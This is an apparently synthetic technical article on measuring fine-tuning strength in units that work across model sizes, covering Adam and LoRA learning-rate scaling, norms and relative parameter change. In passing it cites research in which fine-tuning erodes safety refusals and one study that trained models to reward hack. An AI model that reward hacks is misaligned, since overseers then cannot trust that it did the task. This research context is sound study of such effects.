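# Measuring fine-tuning strength in scale-independent units

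## What a fine-tuning dose is and why comparing model sizes requires one

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller, usually narrower set of examples, such as chemistry questions, a company's support tickets, or calls to software tools. Developers do it to make a general model good at a particular job. The training also has side effects, which are changes in behaviour unrelated to that job. For example, a model may lose skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or begin to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. The base model is the model as it was before the fine-tuning, even if its makers had already trained it to follow instructions.

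Researchers want to know whether fine-tuning causes more side effects in large models than in small ones. Training a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion on the same examples with the same settings is not enough to answer this. If the larger model changes more, it may be more susceptible, so that a given amount of fine-tuning has a greater effect on it, or it may have received more fine-tuning because the same settings pushed it further.

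A model's dose is the amount of fine-tuning it received. Write $D_N(s)$ for the dose that settings $s$ deliver to a model of size $N$, and $R_N(D)$ for the side effect that a dose $D$ produces in it. Claims about susceptibility are about $R_N$, but an experiment with fixed settings measures $R_N(D_N(s))$, and both functions may vary with size. Isolating $R_N$ therefore requires a matched dose, meaning that both models received equal doses in some stated unit.

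Published findings on the effect of model size disagree. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model forgot much less than the 0.5-billion-parameter version after training on translation. Luo and colleagues had reported that forgetting intensifies with scale, according to a survey table in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025). *CapTrack* (2026), which pooled models from several families into small, medium and large groups, found no consistent trend for most capabilities. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that size correlated (r = 0.67) with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave worse on unrelated questions. These studies differ in task, data and side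 effect, so dose need not explain the disagreement, but unequal doses could produce any of the four patterns.

### What happens in a fine-tuning run

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, most of them arranged in matrices. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In supervised fine-tuning, each example has a prompt $x$ and a demonstration answer $y^*$, and the training loss adds up how improbable the model found each token of that answer:

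$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities they produce. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the cross-entropy loss in nats per token. A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. At a loss of 2 nats per token, the model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 14%.

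Training lowers this loss in small steps. At each step, software computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and an optimiser moves the weights in roughly the opposite direction. The learning rate, $\eta$, scales the move. Each step uses a group of examples called a batch, and an epoch is one pass through the dataset.

Most language-model fine-tuning uses the AdamW optimiser. Leaving out a tiny constant in the denominator, *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) gives its rule as

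$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt{V}} + \lambda W\right)$$

where $M$ is a running average of the gradient and $V$ a running average of its square, entry by entry. The $\lambda W$ term is weight decay, a steady pull towards zero. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, separated it from the gradient because the older practice of adding a penalty to the loss is not equivalent to weight decay under adaptive optimisers like Adam. The division by $\sqrt{V}$ matters more for dose. It cancels most of the gradient's own scale, so that each entry moves by approximately the learning rate at every step, a fact that Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses in its analysis of training. How far a whole matrix moves then depends on how many entries it has, which is one reason a fixed learning rate does not fix the dose.

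Full fine-tuning trains all the weights directly. The main alternative is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced to make very large models cheaper to adapt; on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 it cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. LoRA freezes each base matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose scaled product gets added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

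The rank $r$ is the inner dimension of the product and limits how many independent directions the change can use, while $\alpha$ is a constant. Both methods produce a fine-tuned matrix with the same shape as the base matrix. The difference between the two matrices is the update, $\Delta W$, so a researcher can measure LoRA and full fine-tuning in the same way.

### From settings to side effects

Several quantities lie between the fine-tuning settings a researcher chooses and the side effects that worry them. The settings determine how far the weights move, the moved weights change the model's outputs, and the changed outputs lower the loss on the training task.

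| Link in the chain | What a researcher can record there |
|---|---|
| Training settings | Learning rate, steps, epochs, number of examples |
| Movement of the weights | Relative parameter change; spectral norm of the update |
| Change in outputs | KL divergence from the base model |
| Fall in training-task loss | Loss reduction |
| Side effects | Forgetting, harmful answers, broad misalignment |

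The four units that could replace the settings occupy the three middle rows. Two of them need a way to put a single number on a matrix. The Frobenius norm, $\Vert A\Vert_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Relative parameter change divides the Frobenius norm of the update by that of the base weights, $\Vert\Delta W\Vert_F / \Vert W\Vert_F$, so a value of 0.01 means that the weights moved by one per cent of their own size. The spectral norm is, in the definition that Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, use, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector:

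$$\Vert A\Vert_2 = \max_{v \neq 0} \frac{\Vert Av\Vert}{\Vert v\Vert}$$

The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, and it can be much smaller than the Frobenius norm. A square matrix that only rotates vectors has a spectral norm of 1 at any size, but its Frobenius norm is 32 when it has 1,024 rows and 64 when it has 4,096. The two norms are equal for a matrix of rank one, which acts along a single direction. Whether an update looks bigger in a wider model can therefore depend on which norm is used and how many directions the update spreads over.

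KL divergence ignores the weights and compares output probabilities. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible outputs $y$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ more, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose a base model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and fine-tuning makes the two equally likely. Forward KL, here always KL(base || fine-tuned), is 0.37 nats, while reverse KL, KL(fine-tuned || base), is 0.51 nats. Other writers use these names for different pairs of models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, uses reverse KL to compare the model in training with a target policy instead of with the base model. To measure a whole model, a researcher averages the divergence over a set of prompts,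 so the choice of prompts is part of the unit's definition.

Loss reduction is the fall in cross-entropy on held-out examples of the fine-tuning data. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) used it to compare runs on four customer datasets, because absolute loss depended heavily on how many tokens each dataset contained. In 38 of the study's 1,008 planned runs, all at the highest learning rate in the LoRA grid, the model failed to beat its own pretrained baseline. Judged by their settings, these models received the largest dose in the study, but their loss reduction was zero or negative.

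Later in the chain, gains on the training task and side effects elsewhere can also change separately. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on a tool-use task with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The gentler combination ended 1.03 percentage points lower on the task and 9.27 points higher on a suite of earlier capabilities. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40 with no statistically detectable misalignment, which appeared in later steps. A fall in task loss therefore does not itself cause forgetting. Both result from the changed weights, but the loss is measured on the training task and forgetting on everything else.

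### What a good unit should do

A unit for comparing model sizes should mean the same thing at every width and depth. Width is the length of the vector that passes from layer to layer, depth is the number of layers, and larger models usually have more of both. If a reading of 0.01 is a small change to a narrow model and a large one to a wide model, matching the two at 0.01 does little to make them comparable. Yang and colleagues worked out how the spectral norm of updates must scale with width for a layer's outputs to change by a comparable amount. Their analysis covers only width, and a unit that is consistent across widths may not be consistent across depths.

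The reading should also stay the same when someone rewrites the weights without changing the function they compute. For example, if two successive layers are joined by an activation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, multiplying everything in the first layer by 10 and dividing the second layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But an update to the first matrix must then have ten times the spectral norm to produce the same change in behaviour. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used rewritings like this to challenge a popular theory that solutions in flat regions of the loss generalise better. Flatness in weight space depends on an arbitrary choice of parametrisation, so it can be changed without changing the function. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), this result prompted a search for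 measures that rewriting does not affect, including the Fisher–Rao norm. Units based on outputs are also unaffected, provided the prompts stay the same.

The dose also has to be measurable with the access researchers have. Relative parameter change and the spectral norm need the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which rules out closed models. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein could fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service but could not access its intermediate checkpoints. KL divergence needs output probabilities and a choice of prompts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measure it on the new task. Measuring it on every task the model could do before would be ideal for studying forgetting, but they point out that this set is vast or even unbounded.

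Finally, the outcome under study must not define the dose. If a researcher equalizes two models' doses by matching their drop on a general-knowledge test, the models are guaranteed to show equal forgetting on that test. This requirement is in tension with the need for a unit that is unaffected by rewriting. Units further down the chain are closer to behaviour, where rewritings no longer matter, but they are also closer to the side effects being studied. For example, KL divergence measured on harmful requests would be hard to distinguish from a measure of lost safety.

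### Why published results are hard to compare

Most studies report their training settings but not a measured dose. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) observed that researchers studying safety after fine-tuning usually run an experiment once, with a single fixed configuration, and that configurations differ between papers. The effect of training longer was also unsettled. Qi and colleagues had reported slightly fewer harmful answers after five epochs than after one, while Lyu and colleagues found that harm generally rose with more epochs. Few studies had explored the learning rate or the optimiser.

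In their own experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with the same recipe: LoRA, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, batches of 64 and five epochs on 14,624 instruction–response pairs, with five random seeds. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In every case the share rose well above the base model's and either stayed there or kept climbing. After four epochs on the Dolly dataset, the 1B model's score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, so a gap of a few points between two model sizes, each trained once, would mean very little.

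One experiment in the paper bears on dose, though Fraser and colleagues did not design it for that. They kept the questions and the training recipe but replaced the human-written answers with ones Llama-3.2-1B had generated itself, then trained the model on those. The resulting model was far less harmful than the one trained on the human answers. The two runs have the same dose when it is measured in learning rate and epochs. Fraser and colleagues attribute the difference in harmfulness to how new the content was to the model, which a list of training settings does not record.

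They also warn that a fixed number of epochs on datasets of different sizes means different numbers of training steps. In a follow-up, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, the same group (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) trained for five epochs on each of several datasets. One epoch of ARC, their multiple-choice science set, contains 2,201 examples with one-token answers, while one epoch of their Alpaca set contains 12,750 examples and roughly 8.6 million answer tokens. Harmfulness generally rose over the first two epochs and then fell. This is a third result on the effect of training longer, although the datasets and the automated judge had also changed.

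Vishnubhotla and colleagues call earlier experimental settings "limited and seemingly random". As an example, they cite two well-known methods for preserving safety, SaLoRA and SafeLoRA, whose creators tested them with different layers, ranks, learning rates, epochs, harmful questions and judges. They propose anchoring each run to a performance target on the fine-tuning task, which in effect moves the comparison from the top of the chain to the row for training-task loss.

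Later studies have begun to examine the learning rate. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B lost less safety at smaller rates. At $10^{-5}$, only 13.9% of harmful prompts succeeded even after training on the riskiest subset of the data. *DataRx* (2026) found substantial damage to a Mistral model at the conservative rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, and that a higher rate generally gave better task accuracy. Developers who tune for accuracy will tend to pick the higher rate, so studies at conservative rates may understate the risk in practice.

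Even within a single paper, models of different sizes can be fine-tuned with different settings, which makes them hard to compare. Researchers often lower the learning rate in inverse proportion to a model's width, a practice that *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) calls folklore. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) made a looser adjustment when teaching models to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored). It trained models of 7 to 20 billion parameters for 5 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. To keep training stable, which is a sensible reason, it trained 70-billion-parameter models for 10 epochs at a rate between $5\times10^{-6}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$. Learning rate times epochs may not be a valid measure of dose, but by that measure the large models received between a tenth of the small models' dose and the same dose.

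## What a learning rate and a step count deliver at different model sizes

The same learning rate and number of steps can move a large model much further than a small one. A calculation for a single weight matrix explains why and shows that the size of the gap depends on which norm a researcher uses.

### One step of Adam

Take an $n \times n$ weight matrix $W$ in a model of width $n$. Suppose its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Networks usually start training with weights of about this size, because a layer's outputs then stay on the same scale as its inputs at any width. The matrix has $n^2$ entries, so

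$$\Vert W\Vert_F \approx n \cdot \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{n}$$

For a square matrix with these entries, the spectral norm, or largest singular value, is about $2\sigma$ at any width. This follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of large random matrices. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) apply the law to language models in *Small Singular Values Matter*.

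Now fine-tune for one step. At this point Adam's two running averages each contain a single gradient. After the optimiser's standard correction for starting them at zero, $M/\sqrt{V}$ is the gradient divided by its own absolute value, which leaves only the sign. Weight decay aside, every entry with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by $\eta$. The update's Frobenius norm is therefore $\eta n$, and

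$$\frac{\Vert\Delta W\Vert_F}{\Vert W\Vert_F} \approx \frac{\eta n}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\eta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

The spectral norm also depends on how the signs are arranged. For a single token, the gradient is a product $\delta x^\top$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. That matrix has rank one, and so does the matrix of its signs. The two norms of a rank-one matrix are equal, so

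$$\frac{\Vert\Delta W\Vert_2}{\Vert W\Vert_2} \approx \frac{\eta n}{2\sigma}$$

If the signs were random instead, the update would be a random matrix with spectral norm about $2\eta\sqrt{n}$, and its relative spectral change would be $\eta\sqrt{n}/\sigma$, the same as the Frobenius ratio. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) uses similar extremes, "full alignment" and "no alignment", to work out the highest stable learning rate at each width.

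With $\sigma = 1$ and a rank-one gradient, the formulas give these values:

| Width | Learning rate | Relative Frobenius change | Relative spectral change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.00032 | 0.0051 |
| 4,096 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.00064 | 0.0205 |
| 4,096 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.00032 | 0.0102 |
| 4,096 | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.00016 | 0.0051 |

At a fixed learning rate, quadrupling the width doubles the relative Frobenius change and quadruples the relative spectral change. Matching the narrower model's Frobenius change requires halving the wider model's rate, while matching its spectral change requires quartering it, so no single rate matches both.

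The rule of thumb that the learning rate should be divided by width corresponds to the last row, and the argument for it is based on how much the layer's outputs change. When the rank-one update acts on the input that produced it, each output changes by $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute values of $n$ inputs, which grows in proportion to $n$. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, use this to prove that full fine-tuning needs a learning rate proportional to $1/n$ to keep output changes from exploding or vanishing as width grows. Like the calculation above, their proof simplifies training by replacing Adam with an optimiser that uses only the gradient's sign and by computing the loss on a single example.

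### From one step to a whole run

After the first step, the running averages combine gradients that point in partly different directions, so $M/\sqrt{V}$ shrinks. *AdaMuon* (2025) uses 0.2 as this ratio's typical size under Adam, which would mean an average entry moves by about a fifth of the learning rate per step.

Weights end up farther from where they started when their steps go in the same direction. Over 1,000 steps of $0.2\eta$, a weight that always moves in the same direction travels $200\eta$, while one that moves in independent random directions ends up about $6\eta$ from its starting point. A researcher cannot tell from the settings which of these happened. The step count depends on batch size. One epoch of 5,000 examples takes 625 steps with batches of 8 but about 78 with batches of 64.

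Most runs also change the learning rate during training. Cosine decay lowers it from a peak to near zero, so the average rate is about half the peak. A run that holds the rate at that peak can therefore move the weights up to twice as far. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two schedules by training Qwen3-8B with LoRA. At $10^{-4}$, the constant schedule reached a lower loss in all six matched comparisons, by an average of 0.0175 nats. At $10^{-3}$, cosine decay reached a lower loss in all six, by an average of 0.0448 nats. At $3\times10^{-3}$, the constant runs became unstable, and their final losses were 1.7 to 5.0 nats above those of their best checkpoints.

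Rounding can stop weights from changing. Some training setups store weights only in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with coarse spacing between the numbers it can represent. In the 4,096-wide matrix above, a typical weight is about 0.0156 and the next larger bfloat16 number is about 0.00012 away, so a step of 0.00001 rounds back to the original value. If the weights follow a normal distribution, only about a fifth of the entries would change on the first step. In the 1,024-wide matrix, whose entries are larger, about a tenth would change. Setups that keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights avoid this problem.

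Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) also found, in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, that rounding affects how the best learning rate depends on depth. They fully fine-tuned only $k$ of a model's transformer blocks (the repeated layers that make up most of its depth) and froze the rest. With 32-bit master weights, the best rate fell roughly as $1/k$. They explain that each block contributes a similar amount to the fall in loss, so at a fixed rate $k$ blocks reduce the loss $k$ times as much per step as one block. With direct bfloat16 updates, the best rate fell only as $1/\sqrt{k}$, because a lower rate shrinks the steps and also causes rounding to cancel more of them. The pattern held across supervised fine-tuning and preference training on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They varied $k$ within each model, so the results do not directly compare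 a 16-block model with a 32-block one. But if the contributions add up in the same way across models, the loss would fall about twice as much per step in the 32-block model at the same rate.

### How pretraining changes the calculation

The worked example assumes that the base weights still look random and have entries of size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Real base models have been pretrained for a long time, usually with weight decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) explains that weight decay shrinks a matrix while gradient updates enlarge it, until the two balance. At that point the size of a typical entry is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta_{\text{pre}}/\lambda_{\text{pre}}}$, where $\eta_{\text{pre}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{pre}}$ are the pretraining learning rate and weight decay. Width does not appear in this expression.

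The effect on dose depends on how the developer set those two values. Suppose again that one model is four times as wide as another:

- If both had the same pretraining rate and weight decay, their entries would be equally large, and one fine-tuning step would produce the same relative Frobenius change in both.
- If the developer divided the pretraining rate by width and left $\lambda_{\text{pre}}$ alone, the wider model's entries would be half as large, and its relative change would be twice as big, as in the worked example.
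- If the developer also raised $\lambda_{\text{pre}}$ in proportion to width, a combination that makes learning rates transfer better between widths, the relative change would be four times as big.

Weight decay during fine-tuning matters much less. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a weight decay of 0.01, it shrinks the weights by only 0.01% over 1,000 steps.

Pretraining also changes the spectral norm of the base weights. Staats and colleagues compared three pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B, with the random-matrix prediction. Query matrices, which help a model decide which earlier tokens to attend to, had singular values well above the random limit, while those of attention-output matrices stayed much closer to it. Where the base spectral norm exceeds $2\sigma$, the formula overstates the relative spectral change by an amount that differs between types of matrix.

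The rank-one gradient is also an idealisation, because a real batch contains thousands of tokens and its gradient is the sum of a rank-one matrix for each. The maximal update parametrisation (μP), a set of pretraining rules that includes dividing Adam's learning rate by width, makes a corresponding assumption about the alignment between updates and inputs. Kosson and colleagues tested it by pretraining Llama-style models of different widths on batches of about a million tokens, and found that the assumed alignment held only briefly. For most of training, equal relative weight changes produced about equal relative changes in a layer's outputs at both widths, so μP reduced the learning rate too much for the wider model. However, *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) found that alignment still barely depended on width after about 2,000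 batches, much as μP assumes. Both experiments trained models from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts from trained weights and usually uses smaller batches, so neither shows which extreme a fine-tuning run is closer to.

### Why LoRA follows different rules

LoRA applies Adam's steps to $A$ and $B$ instead of to the weight matrix, whose update is $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. Usually $A$ starts with small random entries and $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged before training. The gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, so it is zero at the first step, and Adam changes only $B$, moving each entry by $\eta$.

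For a single token, with entries of $A$ that have variance $1/n$ and a rank much smaller than the width, the first update has

$$\Vert\Delta W\Vert_F = \Vert\Delta W\Vert_2 \approx \alpha\eta\sqrt{\frac{n}{r}}$$

If the layer's inputs have entries of about 1, its outputs change by roughly $\alpha\eta$, regardless of rank or width. Quadrupling the rank therefore halves the first movement of the weights but leaves its effect on that token unchanged, because the lost movement is in random directions that have little to do with the token. In Thinking Machines' experiments, early learning curves at different ranks were so similar that the researchers worried a bug was making their software ignore the rank setting.

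From the second step, $B$ is no longer zero and $A$ begins to move as well. Changes in $A$ line up with the layer's input, so their effect grows with width, and $B$ then multiplies it. In the theory that Chen, Villar and Hayou call Maximal-Update Adaptation, this product of two changes dominates in wide models and makes the change in outputs grow with $\eta^2 n$. They ask what learning rate would keep output changes the same size as both width and rank increase. If $r^{-\gamma}$ is the multiplier in front of $BA$, the answer for the usual starting point is

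$$\eta \propto n^{-1/2}\, r^{-(1-\gamma)/2}$$

Starting with a random $B$ and setting $A$ to zero leads to other rules:

| Method | Multiplier on $BA$ | Learning rate in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, random $A$ | 1 | $n^{-1/2}r^{-1/2}$ |
| LoRA, random $A$ | $1/\sqrt{r}$ | $n^{-1/2}r^{-1/4}$ |
| LoRA, random $A$ | $1/r$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| LoRA, random $B$ | 1 | $n^{-1}$ |
| Full fine-tuning | none | $n^{-1}$ |

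The third row is standard LoRA with a constant $\alpha$. Its best learning rate should not depend on rank, and should halve when width quadruples. In learning-rate sweeps on several models, including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, the best rates for different ranks were typically within a factor of two of each other in the setups where the theory predicts no dependence on rank. With a random $B$ and a multiplier of 1, the best LoRA rate also matched the best rate for full fine-tuning in most models. These experiments varied rank within each model, so they test the predictions about rank much more directly than those about width.

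A LoRA learning rate is also hard to interpret without the other settings. Thinking Machines shows that with Adam, halving $\alpha$ while doubling both the starting scale of $A$ and its learning rate leaves the run unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant in Adam's denominator. The effective learning rate also rises during training, even when the nominal one is constant, because changes in $A$ have more effect as $B$ grows from zero. The first 100 steps of a LoRA run may therefore change the model less than the next 100.

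### Which learning rates work best at each size

Instead of deriving the right learning rate from theory, researchers can try several on each model and keep the one with the lowest loss. Thinking Machines did this with 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, and fitted a formula to the results. The version in the documentation for Tinker, its fine-tuning service, Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, is

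$$\eta = 5\times10^{-5} \cdot M \cdot \left(\frac{2000}{H}\right)^{P}$$

where $H$ is the model's width, $M$ is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning, and $P$ is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. For LoRA, the formula recommends about $4.9\times10^{-4}$ for Llama-3.2-1B and $1.7\times10^{-4}$ for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which is four times as wide. Across the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the recommendation falls only from $5.3\times10^{-4}$ to $4.6\times10^{-4}$. The company reports that these rates gave losses within 0.5% of the best that exhaustive sweeps found.

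The LoRA multiplier has been harder to explain. A theoretical argument suggested that it should equal the width divided by $2\alpha$. An early version of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommended multipliers of 32 for Llama-3.2-1B and 128 for Llama-3.1-70B, which match this formula when $\alpha$ is 32. The sweep instead found a multiplier of 9.8 that did not depend on width, and the current *LoRA Primer* recommends about 10 for every model. For a 70B model, the early advice gives a LoRA learning rate almost 13 times as high, relative to full fine-tuning, as the current advice does.

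O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten ran a similar sweep in 2026 on nine Qwen3 and Llama models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each run trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples from one of four customer datasets, with cosine decay. The best LoRA learning rate was $10^{-3}$ across all sizes and both families, and using it everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each case. The best rate for full fine-tuning was near $3\times10^{-5}$, about 33 times lower.

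At $3\times10^{-3}$, the highest rate tested, LoRA training sometimes broke down, mostly in the larger models. All 24 runs whose loss finished well above its lowest point were at this rate. Of the 38 runs that failed to beat their baseline, 16 were of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest Llama in the sweep. It failed with every combination of dataset and batch size. A rate can therefore be near the optimum for every model in a comparison and still be much closer to causing instability in the large ones.

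In both sweeps, the best rate for Qwen barely changes with size, but the Llama results seem to conflict. Thinking Machines' exponent of 0.781 means that the best rate should fall by about 42% between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, while O'Neill and colleagues found no reliable fall for LoRA. Their result is weak evidence against the exponent, because their sweep had only three Llama models, the widest just twice as wide as the narrowest, and neighbouring learning rates were about a factor of three apart. For full fine-tuning, their 95% interval for the Llama exponent runs from 0.00 to 0.97, which includes both a flat optimum and Thinking Machines' value. The failures of Llama-3.1-8B at the top rate also suggest that larger Llamas tolerate less, although this doesn't show that their best rate is lower.

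The sweeps also found different optimal LoRA rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Tinker formula gives about $2.9\times10^{-4}$, less than a third of the Baseten optimum. Part of the gap probably comes from the schedule, since Thinking Machines used a constant rate, while Baseten used cosine decay, which halves the average rate. The best LoRA rate is also higher for short runs because $B$ has less time to grow. Thinking Machines suggests a multiplier of around 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, and some of the Baseten runs were that short.

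### Why the best learning rate is not a matched dose

Training a small and a large model each at its own best learning rate tunes both well, but it doesn't ensure that they receive equal doses of fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' tutorial on hyperparameter sweeps defines the best rate as the one with the lowest training loss, and O'Neill and colleagues used loss on held-out examples. Neither criterion measures how far the weights moved.

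The fitted exponents show how unequal the doses can be. If the best rate falls with width as $n^{-P}$, the idealised first step of full fine-tuning produces a relative Frobenius change proportional to $n^{1/2-P}$ and a relative spectral change proportional to $n^{1-P}$. For a model four times as wide as another, the ratios between the two models' changes are:

| Learning-rate rule | Relative Frobenius change | Relative spectral change |
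|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Qwen formula ($P=0.0775$) | 1.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Llama formula ($P=0.781$) | 0.7 times | 1.4 times |

Tuned Qwen models would therefore receive doses almost as unequal as they would without any adjustment to the learning rate. The wider of the tuned Llama models would receive a smaller dose than the narrower one by the Frobenius measure, but a larger dose by the spectral measure.

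The best rate is also poorly defined, because loss often changes little across a wide range of rates. Two rates that differ by a factor of three may reach nearly the same loss, even though the higher one can move the weights up to three times as far. The best rate depends on the data too. Across the four Baseten datasets, it rose with the number of tokens per example, by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 for LoRA and 1.8 to 2.1 for full fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues found that small differences in task performance can come with large differences in side effects.

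Comparing models at their own best learning rates shows which will have more side effects when developers tune each one for the task. But it cannot separate a model's susceptibility from the dose of training it received. To do that, researchers need to measure how much training changed each model, most directly by comparing its weights before and after.

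## Relative parameter change

Relative parameter change is the simplest of these comparisons. For a single matrix, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\Vert\Delta W\Vert_F}{\Vert W\Vert_F}$$

The ratio measures only how far the weights moved, not the direction or rank of the update or how sensitive the model's behaviour is to it. Even as a measure of distance, it is ambiguous because a language model has hundreds of matrices and researchers combine them in different ways.

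### Combining many matrices

One option is to compute the ratio for each matrix and average the results, as Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, did for models that process photographs and satellite images. Another is to treat a group of matrices as one long list of numbers:

$$\rho_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \Vert\Delta W_i\Vert_F^2}{\sum_i \Vert W_i\Vert_F^2}}$$

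The group can be a single layer or the whole model. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) pools the whole model. The squared pooled ratio is an average of the individual matrices' squared ratios, weighted by each matrix's share of the total squared norm. Matrices with large norms therefore dominate the result, whether or not they affect the model's behavior more.

This makes the pooled ratio misleading. Suppose a model applies two linear maps in succession, each with norm 1, and fine-tuning changes the first by 0.1 and leaves the second alone. Dividing the first map and its update by 10 and multiplying the second map by 10 leaves both the model's function and the change in that function the same.

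| | First map: norm, change | Second map: norm, change | Ratio for each map | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.071 |
| Rewritten | 0.1, 0.01 | 10, 0 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.001 |

The pooled ratio falls by a factor of about 70, while the per-matrix ratios stay fixed. Transformers contain pairs of matrices that allow this rescaling, such as the value and output matrices in attention. Nobody rescales a model this way between two measurements, but two base models can differ in how their weights are balanced, and the pooled ratio would then differ for equivalent updates. Reporting the ratio for each matrix, or at least the median and range across matrices, avoids this problem.

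### Which parameters to include

Embeddings are the tables that turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into token probabilities at the output. They make up about 27% of the parameters of Qwen2.5-0.5B but about 14% of those of Qwen2.5-7B, so including them affects the two models differently. The smaller model uses one table for both jobs, which a researcher should count once, as Shiromani does, while the larger model has two tables. When Shiromani fine-tuned the larger model, about 4.5% of its parameters never changed, because they were input vectors for tokens that did not appear in training. Every parameter in the smaller model changed, because its shared table is also used to calculate the output, which involves every token.

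Leaving out embeddings can miss the largest weight changes. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports that the input embeddings and output head changed most, both in continued pretraining on Tibetan and in later fine-tuning. A ratio that covers only the layers in between would understate fine-tuning strength in such a study, so it makes sense to report embeddings separately.

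Normalisation gains are a smaller issue. A gain is a number that multiplies one channel of the vector passing between layers. Gains often start at 1, so a vector of $n$ gains has norm $\sqrt{n}$, the same as an $n \times n$ matrix of random weights with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. Adam's first step changes every parameter by the same amount, so the relative change is $\eta$ for the gains and $\eta\sqrt{n}$ for the matrix, which is 64 times larger at width 4,096. In a layer with seven matrices and two gain vectors, all of equal norm, including gains that barely move would lower the pooled ratio by about 12%.

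Some software folds each set of gains into the matrix that follows it, multiplying every column by its own factor. This can change even the ratio for a single matrix. Take a 2 × 2 identity matrix and suppose fine-tuning adds 0.1 to its top-left entry, which gives a ratio of 0.071. Folding a gain of 10 into the first column changes the entry to 10 and the update to 1, so the ratio rises to 0.10. Researchers comparing two models should therefore store both in the same form.

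With LoRA, a researcher must decide whether to count the matrices that LoRA does not adapt. Including them enlarges the denominator without changing the numerator. If the adapted matrices hold a quarter of the model's squared norm, the whole-model ratio is half the ratio for the adapted matrices alone.

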